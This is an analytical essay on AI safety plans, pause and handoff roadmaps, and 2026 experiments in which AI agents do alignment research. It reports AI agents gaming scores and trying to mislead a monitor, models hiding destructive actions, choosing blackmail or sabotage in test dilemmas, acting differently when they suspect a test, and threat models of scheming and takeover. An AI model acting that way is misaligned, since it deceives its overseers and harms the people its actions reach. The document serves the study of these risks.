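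The group moved its forecast by about a year because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The group was right to respond to such important evidence, but the forecast could move back just as easily, because the change rests on one loose estimate.

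The group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in enough detail to be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But if METR is right, the speed-up that comes from AI itself is about five months ahead of the scenario.

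That is a good result for such a specific prediction, but so far people have only been able to check the early part, about benchmarks, revenue and coding. The part that matters most for safety, the scenario's account of how AI systems would behave once they ran the research, is still untested.

### A plan for a company that will wait three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research asked what to tell a company that expected AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He offered a first answer, mainly to prompt better ones. His median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher was 2027. He argued that anyone who gave such timelines even a 10% chance should want a plan for them.

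Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop racing, that governments would change little, and that researchers would have only better versions of the tools they already had. Under those conditions he thought a company had to achieve at least two things:

- It must keep its model secure by the time the model can replace a top researcher. Hobbhahn asked for at least the fourth of five levels in a well-known report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If someone stole the weights, or the model copied itself elsewhere, nobody could be sure that the company's safety measures were still in use.
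- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, for instance tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. The company can meet this condition with an AI that doesn't scheme, or by catching or blocking the schemes of one that does.

If both held, the company could use the AI to do perhaps a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and so prepare for the next system.

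These minimum requirements are weaker than safe usability. A company could meet both with an honest AI that produced convincing but wrong alignment research, the failure that worries Wentworth and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers. The omission is understandable because Hobbhahn was trying to prevent the worst outcomes first, but a company that did everything on the list would still need a way to tell whether the research was sound.

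The plan has two layers. The first is the work Hobbhahn considered indispensable: keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to their real reasons, monitoring it closely, preparing control measures in case that reasoning stops being readable, understanding scheming much better, testing all of this, and tightening security. The second is work he considered important but less urgent, such as better alignment training, research into how models work internally, published safety plans and a culture that puts safety first. He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone had thought of seatbelts or airbags.

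He was open about the proposal's faults. He wanted companies to accept double the running cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost where the stakes were high, to keep reasoning readable. A company that refused to wait more than three months might also refuse to accept these costs. He also hadn't shown that the measures would fail in different situations from one another, so one clever model might get past several of them.

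### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, liked the plan but objected to "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality". Hobbhahn had written that a plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. Shah asked readers to imagine a company that keeps the AI's reasoning readable and monitors it, but has no other control as a second line of defence. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's claim means this company would very probably fail. Shah couldn't see how anyone could believe that and still expect the full plan to work.

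To illustrate the objection, let $m$ be the chance that monitoring misses a scheming AI, and $k$ the chance that control then fails to stop it. The company without control fails with probability $m$, and the company with the full plan fails with probability $mk$. If failure without control is very likely, say $m = 0.9$, monitoring catches only one schemer in ten. The full plan then reduces the risk to 9% only if control stops nine in ten of the schemers that monitoring misses. Control would be stopping most of the schemers, although Hobbhahn had called monitoring the main defence wherever reasoning stays readable.

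Shah thought that readable, faithful reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first such AI from scheming successfully. He also thought things might go well without the fourth level of security, if only by luck. He agreed that the measures could be worth taking, because they could reduce risk even if they weren't indispensable.

Shah's logic is right, and it implies that a company that can't do everything on the list shouldn't conclude that the rest is pointless. But his optimism depends on the AI's reasoning staying readable. It also covers only the first AI that speeds up alignment research, and he left open what would happen after that.

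### Five levels of political will

Hobbhahn fixed the delay at three months. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) lets the delay vary and sorts possible futures by how much the people in charge are willing to do about misalignment risk. The table follows an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt (2025).

| Plan | Political will | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
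| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled approach to powerful AI |
| B | The US government secures time | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months, ending in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | Little support from the institution | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
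| E | Almost none | Almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to create more political will |

The abstract puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. On those figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A technical advance would have to be very good to lower the risk as much as a modest improvement in politics would.

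The difference reflects more than the value of time. Plan A assumes ten years, but also governments that take the danger seriously and companies that do as they are told. The figures don't show how much of the benefit would remain if a company had ten years but careless leaders.

According to the abstract, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stressed the role of companies' staff and leaders. This focus makes sense, even though Plan A is much safer, if the better plans are unlikely and extra work can still improve the worse ones.

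### The roadmap's three thresholds

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario for Plan A in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict that it will happen. Greenblatt and a co-author wrote an alignment roadmap to accompany it. The roadmap deals mostly with the harsher conditions of Plan C, where a responsible company is ahead by one to twelve months and will make serious sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months, but won't give up its lead entirely. They describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

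It relies on three levels of AI capability:

- *Initial transformative AI* makes the labour of AI research more than three times as productive, or can do virtually the whole job of a fairly senior research engineer as it was in early 2025.
- The *minimum level for handoff* is the lowest level of general ability at which people could hand over to AI. A system at this level need not be aligned yet. It has to be capable enough that handoff would work if people aligned it and strengthened a few particular skills.
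- The *maximum controllable level* is the highest at which control still works. Above it, either the AI can beat the safeguards or the safeguards cost too much for the useful work they allow.

A leading company may already be near the first threshold. METR's estimate isn't enough to tell, because it is of the overall pace of progress, while the threshold is defined by labour alone. But doubling the pace probably takes more than double the labour, since the supply of chips doesn't grow as fast.

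Greenblatt and his co-author expect the maximum controllable level to be above the minimum level for handoff, though they aren't sure. The plan depends on this order, because otherwise a company would lose control of its AI before the AI was good enough to take over the work.

### Four phases

The thresholds divide the plan into four phases. The preparation phase is already under way and lasts until initial transformative AI. AI systems in this phase are too weak to pose major existential risks by themselves or to transform safety research.

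In the second phase, the company keeps increasing capabilities while it guards against scheming and tries to get as much useful safety work as possible from its AI. Once the AI reaches the minimum capability level for handoff, the company stops increasing general capabilities and the third phase, a pause, begins. During the pause, the company spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy enough and good enough at safety work for handoff. It has reason to extend the pause if it finds evidence of scheming, and to shorten it if a rival is close behind.

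The fourth phase begins with handoff, when the AI systems take over making the overall strategy and people at the company no longer need one. These systems might find an alignment method practical enough for rivals to adopt, stay ahead of everyone else, or get others to slow down. They start with whatever lead the company still has, so the company shouldn't use it all up on the pause.

### Why the plan includes a pause

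The roadmap contains a rough estimate of how much AI will help safety research compared with AI research in general. In one version, the speed-up of safety work equals the speed-up of AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. Using the symbols from the race between alignment and capabilities,

$$a = c^{0.6}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{a}{c} = c^{-0.4}.$$

When AI makes AI research labour 3 times as productive, safety work goes about 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times it goes about 5 times as fast, and at 100 times about 16. Safety work speeds up at every stage but falls further behind, as $a/c$ drops from 0.64 to 0.34 and then to 0.16. In the earlier example, in which alignment needed twenty years and superintelligence ten, alignment came first only if $a/c$ was above 2, but under this rule $a/c$ stays below 1.

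The rule is a guess, and it treats labour as the only input to research. Safety work probably gains more from extra labour than capabilities work does, since it relies less on computing power, so the true gap may be smaller. But unless the rule is badly wrong, stronger AI won't let alignment catch up while capabilities research continues at full speed. Pausing capabilities research would give alignment a chance to catch up.

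### Why pause at the second threshold

The later a company pauses, the more its AI can speed up safety work during the pause, and the more closely the systems it studies resemble the ones it is worried about. This is a reason to wait, but only if control keeps the risk fairly low in the meantime.

Greenblatt and his co-author expect most of the benefit of waiting to disappear once AI passes the minimum level for handoff. People have to understand the research well enough to know it is right, and smarter AI systems would have to wait for them. A more capable AI is also harder to trust.

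They would pause earlier in some cases. A company with a large lead could stop before the threshold and still have enough time when it got there. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and methods, a company that slowed down would give up almost none of its lead, because China would slow down too. The case for pausing early is less clear when control is failing. A company might want to stop as soon as it doubted that it could control anything smarter, but under Plan C the two think total risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger at this stage to leave more time for a safe handoff.

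In other cases they would go further before pausing or handing over:

- The AI's ability limits the research more than people's understanding does, and control still works on smarter systems.
- The company has a method that it is confident will prevent scheming at higher levels, but hasn't finished preparing for handoff.
- The company wants a way out other than handoff, such as whole brain emulation. Greenblatt thinks that might take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous investment, though he has very little confidence in the figure and considers it almost hopeless under Plan C.
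- The safety team can't stop the company, as under Plan D, and needs a more capable AI to finish even the most basic preparation.

The roadmap also includes an option in which the company stops altogether and lets a rival take the lead. The company could put everything into safety and give the results to whoever reached handoff first, and its sacrifice might convince governments that the danger was real. But the rival might not use the results well, and few chief executives would agree to stop.

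Greenblatt and his co-author warn that even if a company follows the plan, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months is too little time to reach high confidence. They also expect companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan requires, for instance by keeping people formally in charge for too long. The roadmap is best understood as advice on using limited time well, and it doesn't support the view that this time is enough.

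### How much work a pause yields

For a company that can pause for four months, waiting for a more capable AI before pausing looks well worth it. If its current AI makes safety research three times as fast, the pause yields 12 months' worth of work at human speed. If the company waits for an AI that makes research ten times as fast, the same pause yields 40 months' worth.

Now let a fifth of the work stay at human speed, because people have to read the results, make decisions or wait for an experiment that no AI can hurry. If the pause lasts $T$ months, AI speeds up the rest of the work by a factor $s$, and a share $h$ stays at human speed, the pause yields

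$$\frac{T}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

months of work. The table shows the results for a four-month pause.

| Speed-up from AI | If all the work speeds up | If a fifth stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 10-fold | 40 months | 14.3 months |
| 30-fold | 120 months | 17.6 months |
| 100-fold | 400 months | 19.2 months |

The stronger AI now yields about 1.7 times as much work as the weaker one, down from 3.3 times. No AI, however fast, can get more than 20 months of work out of the pause.

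Waiting may also leave less time to pause, for instance if a rival steals the company's methods. If all the work speeds up, a pause with the 10-fold AI needs to last only 1.2 months to match four months with the 3-fold AI. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, the pause needs to last 2.4 months, so waiting can shorten it by much less before the company gets less work done.

The human share might also rise above a fifth, because people may need longer to check the stronger AI's work if it is harder to follow. At two-fifths, the 10-fold AI yields 8.7 months of work, almost exactly what the 3-fold AI yielded at one-fifth, so the company would have taken on a more dangerous system for almost no gain. Better ways to check research could therefore help more than a faster AI.

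These inputs are illustrative, and the experts' own estimates are not much more certain. Greenblatt's co-author gave an 80% range of 5-fold to 100-fold for how much AI would speed up AI research at the minimum level for handoff. Under the 0.6 rule, safety research would then go 2.6 to 16 times as fast, and a four-month pause would yield about 11 to 63 months of work.

### How much lead to leave for the AI

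The more time a company spends on the pause, the less its AI systems will have after handoff, when they will need some to keep each new generation trustworthy while rivals catch up. In his Redwood Research post on handoff, Greenblatt guesses that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month of lead time, though he put a question mark after the 90%.

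One month is less than many people would expect. Greenblatt's reasons are that the AI systems can obtain more time for themselves once they are in charge, and that safety work should benefit more than capabilities work as AI labour becomes abundant. But he doesn't derive the figure from a calculation, and it depends mostly on the condition "with a good start". If a company has a 50% chance of giving its AI a good start, and a bad start leads to failure, the overall chance of success is about 45%.

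If one month is right, a company with a nine-month lead, the top of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, can pause for eight months. If AI makes four-fifths of the work three times faster and the rest goes at human speed, the company can do about 17 months' worth of human-speed work during that pause. A company with a two-month lead can pause for one month and do about two months' worth. Greenblatt expects that developers won't know how much lead their AI needs and will have to guess when the time comes.

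Very little data supports any of these numbers. Forecasts of arrival dates have at least a short record, which mostly shows that progress was faster than people expected. No company has paused at the minimum level for handoff, no AI has taken over a company's strategy, and none has seized power, so nobody can check an estimate of 7% or 90% against past cases. Such figures are useful for comparing plans and finding where experts disagree, but a company shouldn't treat them as measurements when it decides how much risk to accept. Researchers can already start to measure how much AI speeds up safety work and how much of that work still has to wait for people.

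## Experiments in which AI does alignment research

In 2026 researchers began to measure how well AI agents do alignment research by giving them real problems and letting them run their own experiments. They nearly always chose problems that a computer could score. For example, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that, with very little human help, reduces faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most of this work came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so a company with a stake in the answer was testing its own models. Anthropic published the code for the main experiments, so outsiders can repeat them.

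### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than people. The aim is for the strong model to outperform the weak one by using what it already knows to avoid repeating the weak model's mistakes.

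The score is called *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy if trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels scores 0.75.

Both models were small, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, and their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 including computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

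One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, favoured examples whose label matched the labels of similar examples, measuring similarity with the strong model's internal representations. Wen and colleagues found some of the ideas alien, but understood and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. This supports Leike's claim that judging an idea is easier than coming up with it, at least when researchers already have a score to identify the ideas worth reading.

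The comparison with people is less clear than it looks from the numbers. The agents had several times as many working hours as two people have in a week. They could also submit unlimited answers to the server that marked the test, so they were in effect practising on the test, which means 0.97 is probably too high.

The agents did much better when each began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. A fixed workflow made them do worse, because they could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

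### Transfer and cheating

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that on new tasks the best method scored 0.94 for checking answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 for checking computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The model improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect their implementation was at fault, because they tested only one idea and used only a simple way of drawing out what the model already knew. A single failed attempt is weak evidence, but the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. Success on a small model isn't enough, because a developer needs methods that work on its most powerful models.

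The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the exercise was to learn from the weak model's judgements. Some agents kept the highest-scoring of many random runs, and some worked out hidden answers from changes in their score.

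None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using tricks. People could recognize the tricks because they knew exactly what the exercise was meant to test. Tricks would probably be harder to recognize on a new measure of honesty, because it is harder to say exactly what such a measure is meant to test.

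### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on a task closer to the work developers do before releasing a model. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small open models with two to seven billion parameters. The faults were sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, concealing uncertainty, giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and obeying *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in text the model is reading).

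Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, after four others had surveyed the published research. Each agent repeated the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, then choose a method.
2. Describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.
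4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score for the other agents to see.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks for the fault it targeted. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares as a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

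According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke the fault. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

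The methods also made the models less useful. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### Deception, from proposal to result

For deception, the agents worked on Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Deception here meant giving a false answer, under pressure from the prompt, to a question the model otherwise answers correctly. Gemma correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may name Sydney if a user offers it $200 to say what they want to hear or asks it to continue a text that makes the same mistake.

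One agent reasoned that Gemma had learned the facts and that pressure changed only the answers it gave. Training Gemma to ignore whatever people added to a question might stop this, but would also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true. Gemma had to correct the false statement and respond normally to the true one. The agent also added questions asked under pressure, for which the right answer was the one Gemma had given without pressure, and formatting instructions that Gemma should follow. The training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, built from Gemma's own answers.

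This method was the best of more than 150 attempts and closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. It also worked on the unseen benchmark and on a model 4.5 times as large. Across several runs on deception, the agents' best methods averaged 85%.

Gemma improved less in the Petri audits. An AI judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10, and in three-turn conversations Gemma's average fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible rating. The audits and the benchmarks aren't equivalent measures, since the auditor tries to provoke lies and one bad lie can give a whole conversation a poor rating. But closing 82% of the gap on the benchmarks clearly doesn't mean that the model has stopped deceiving people in 82% of situations.

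### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

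The agents were also much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them working for 6.4 hours would cost roughly $130. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each fault. Chen and colleagues therefore don't regard this as a direct comparison. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the top method works. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

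On deception, the size of the agents' lead depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 82%. Anthropic says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed more than 60%. Both relied on the same central insight, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' advantage here came less from a deeper understanding of deception than from being able to try many versions.

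Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea to develop first and 30 times without one, and the results were similar. On jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents' early methods were more varied, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better.

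Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues may have got a different result because their agents all began by surveying the literature, which gave them many ideas to choose from. Most of those ideas came from people. Their experiment suggests that a person needn't choose which published idea an agent tries first, but it doesn't show that agents could manage without human research.

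### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of bootstrapping. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general index). The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

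This is encouraging for bootstrapping, but the experiment tested only part of what a real step would involve. Sonnet tried to raise its score on a Petri audit, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit. Anthropic's normal training has many aims beyond fixing these ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks. People had also decided what the audit should look for. Sonnet didn't have to judge whether Opus was scheming, which is the central question in the chain of safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

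In another test, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in an open model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version scored 48, more than twice the winner's 22, but Chen and colleagues' automatic checks rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that failed the checks, 69 failed at least partly for this reason. The researchers knew that refusing more often is the easiest way to look safe, so they had added a check for it beforehand. Without this check, the agents' best result would have been a much less helpful model.

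### Whether a higher score means a safer model

Agents that optimised for a single benchmark produced methods that hardly worked on others. One team's method closed 71% of the gap on one prompt injection benchmark but only 2% on a second, and on a third the trained model did worse than the untrained one. The main experiment therefore used several benchmarks for each fault.

Even with several, the score was a good guide only up to a point. For two faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different places on the leaderboard. The table gives the average ratings, where lower is safer.

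| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audits, models from the middle of the leaderboard were much safer than those from the bottom, but models from the top were not much safer than those from the middle. Chen and colleagues are unsure why. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful beyond a certain score, or such small models may not be able to become much safer. Either way, a developer comparing two good methods by their benchmark scores would learn little about which one produced the safer model.

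A monitor searched all 1,601 records of the agents' work and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others had made training data that imitated a benchmark, or had tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden step. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, in which they often admitted what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open.

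Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Agents can only raise scores on existing benchmarks, so they can't use this method on a failure that nobody has noticed. None of the ten failures is scheming, and a scheming model could do well on all of these benchmarks.

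### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers with limited computing power also need to choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight problems from AI research generally, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts, so its results apply as much to capabilities research as to alignment.

A model or a human expert proposed experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran all of them. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

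The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the test may not have required new ideas.

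Claude Fable 5.1's weakness in judging results matters more for safety. It rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best human researchers first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. An agent that mistakes chance variation for a real effect could mislead the people who write a safety assessment.

Much alignment research has no agreed measure of success, so one variation of the test is especially relevant. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, so the models had to work out what would count as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts hadn't faced the harder version. Still, a drop is what one would expect if models depend heavily on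 having a score.

### Research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested AI models on judging proposals for safety research, a task with no objective answer. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one proposal to the other, then asked AI models which proposal the researcher had preferred.

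The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others were close to 50%, the score they would get by guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable's result is only just better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

The human judgements are a fairly weak standard. Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies only to pairs chosen because the preference was clear. The models also could not discuss their answers with anyone. All the proposals were for empirical work, which should be easier to judge than conceptual research.

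Researchers are still building tests for conceptual questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is part of a project to make AI better at helping people reason about such questions, for example in ethics. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses such a dataset, with 287 positions and 763 critiques of them written by people. A human rater has scored each critique for qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. A model rates the same critiques and does well if its ratings are close to the human ones.

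This gives researchers a usable number, but it measures agreement with a person, including any biases that person has. Rating a short critique is also much easier than finding an assumption a whole field has overlooked.

Work that stays at human speed limits the total gain here, as it does during a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that half of alignment research has a score, and that AI speeds up only that half, by a factor of 100. Alignment research as a whole would then go about twice as fast. If nine-tenths of capabilities research has a score, the same AI would make capabilities research as a whole about nine times faster.

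Anthropic hopes that agents can help change this. If agents found a much better way for weak models to supervise strong ones, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. But the method would have to generalize well beyond the data the agents used to discover it, and the one method Anthropic has tried at production scale made no measurable difference.

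## What tests and incidents show about current models

Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outscored two researchers at weak-to-strong training. But in January 2026, an early version of the model broke into outside organisations' computers during a security test. A safely usable AI needs to behave well as well as be good at alignment research, and being good at the research doesn't guarantee that it will behave well.

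Current models are useful for research that people check closely or that a computer can score, but the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to trust them much beyond that. Some of this evidence comes from tests, in which developers set up a situation and count how often a model misbehaves. The resulting rate may hold only for artificial situations. The rest comes from unplanned incidents, which show what a model can do to real people but are too few to give a reliable rate.

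### Destructive shortcuts

Models sometimes do damage because it is the quickest way to finish a job. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test for destructive actions 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time and Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. Anthropic also found several destructive actions that Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos had not disclosed. It found none by the final version of Mythos Preview, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

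This is a large improvement, but even a low failure rate can matter when agents do a lot of work. If agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, as in Clymer's example, and one task in a hundred creates the same temptation as the test, a 0.8% failure rate would lead to about four destructive actions every five days, on average.

### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need its good behaviour to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option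 22% of the time on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better.

A far smaller set of examples that hardly resembled the test produced the same improvement. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain and no action to take. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

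| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also gives its reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice also improved the model's results in a broader audit more than either set of dilemmas with reasons did. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model still made the harmful choice 19% of the time.

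Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, on dilemmas like the ones in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. The training had made the test less informative without making the model much safer, which is the problem MacDermott described.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers do a lot of it after such training.

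The dilemmas cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and most of the experiments used small or mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if the rest of its training rewards it.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, was less encouraging seven months later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which ones generalised best, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. A developer with only a few months would have to find the methods that generalise, and could recognise them only by using tests it had not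 already trained on.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a test that developers have kept out of training is less useful if the model recognises it as a test. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

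A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, so Anthropic looked for cases in which the suspicion made a difference. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this awareness had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises these results because Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

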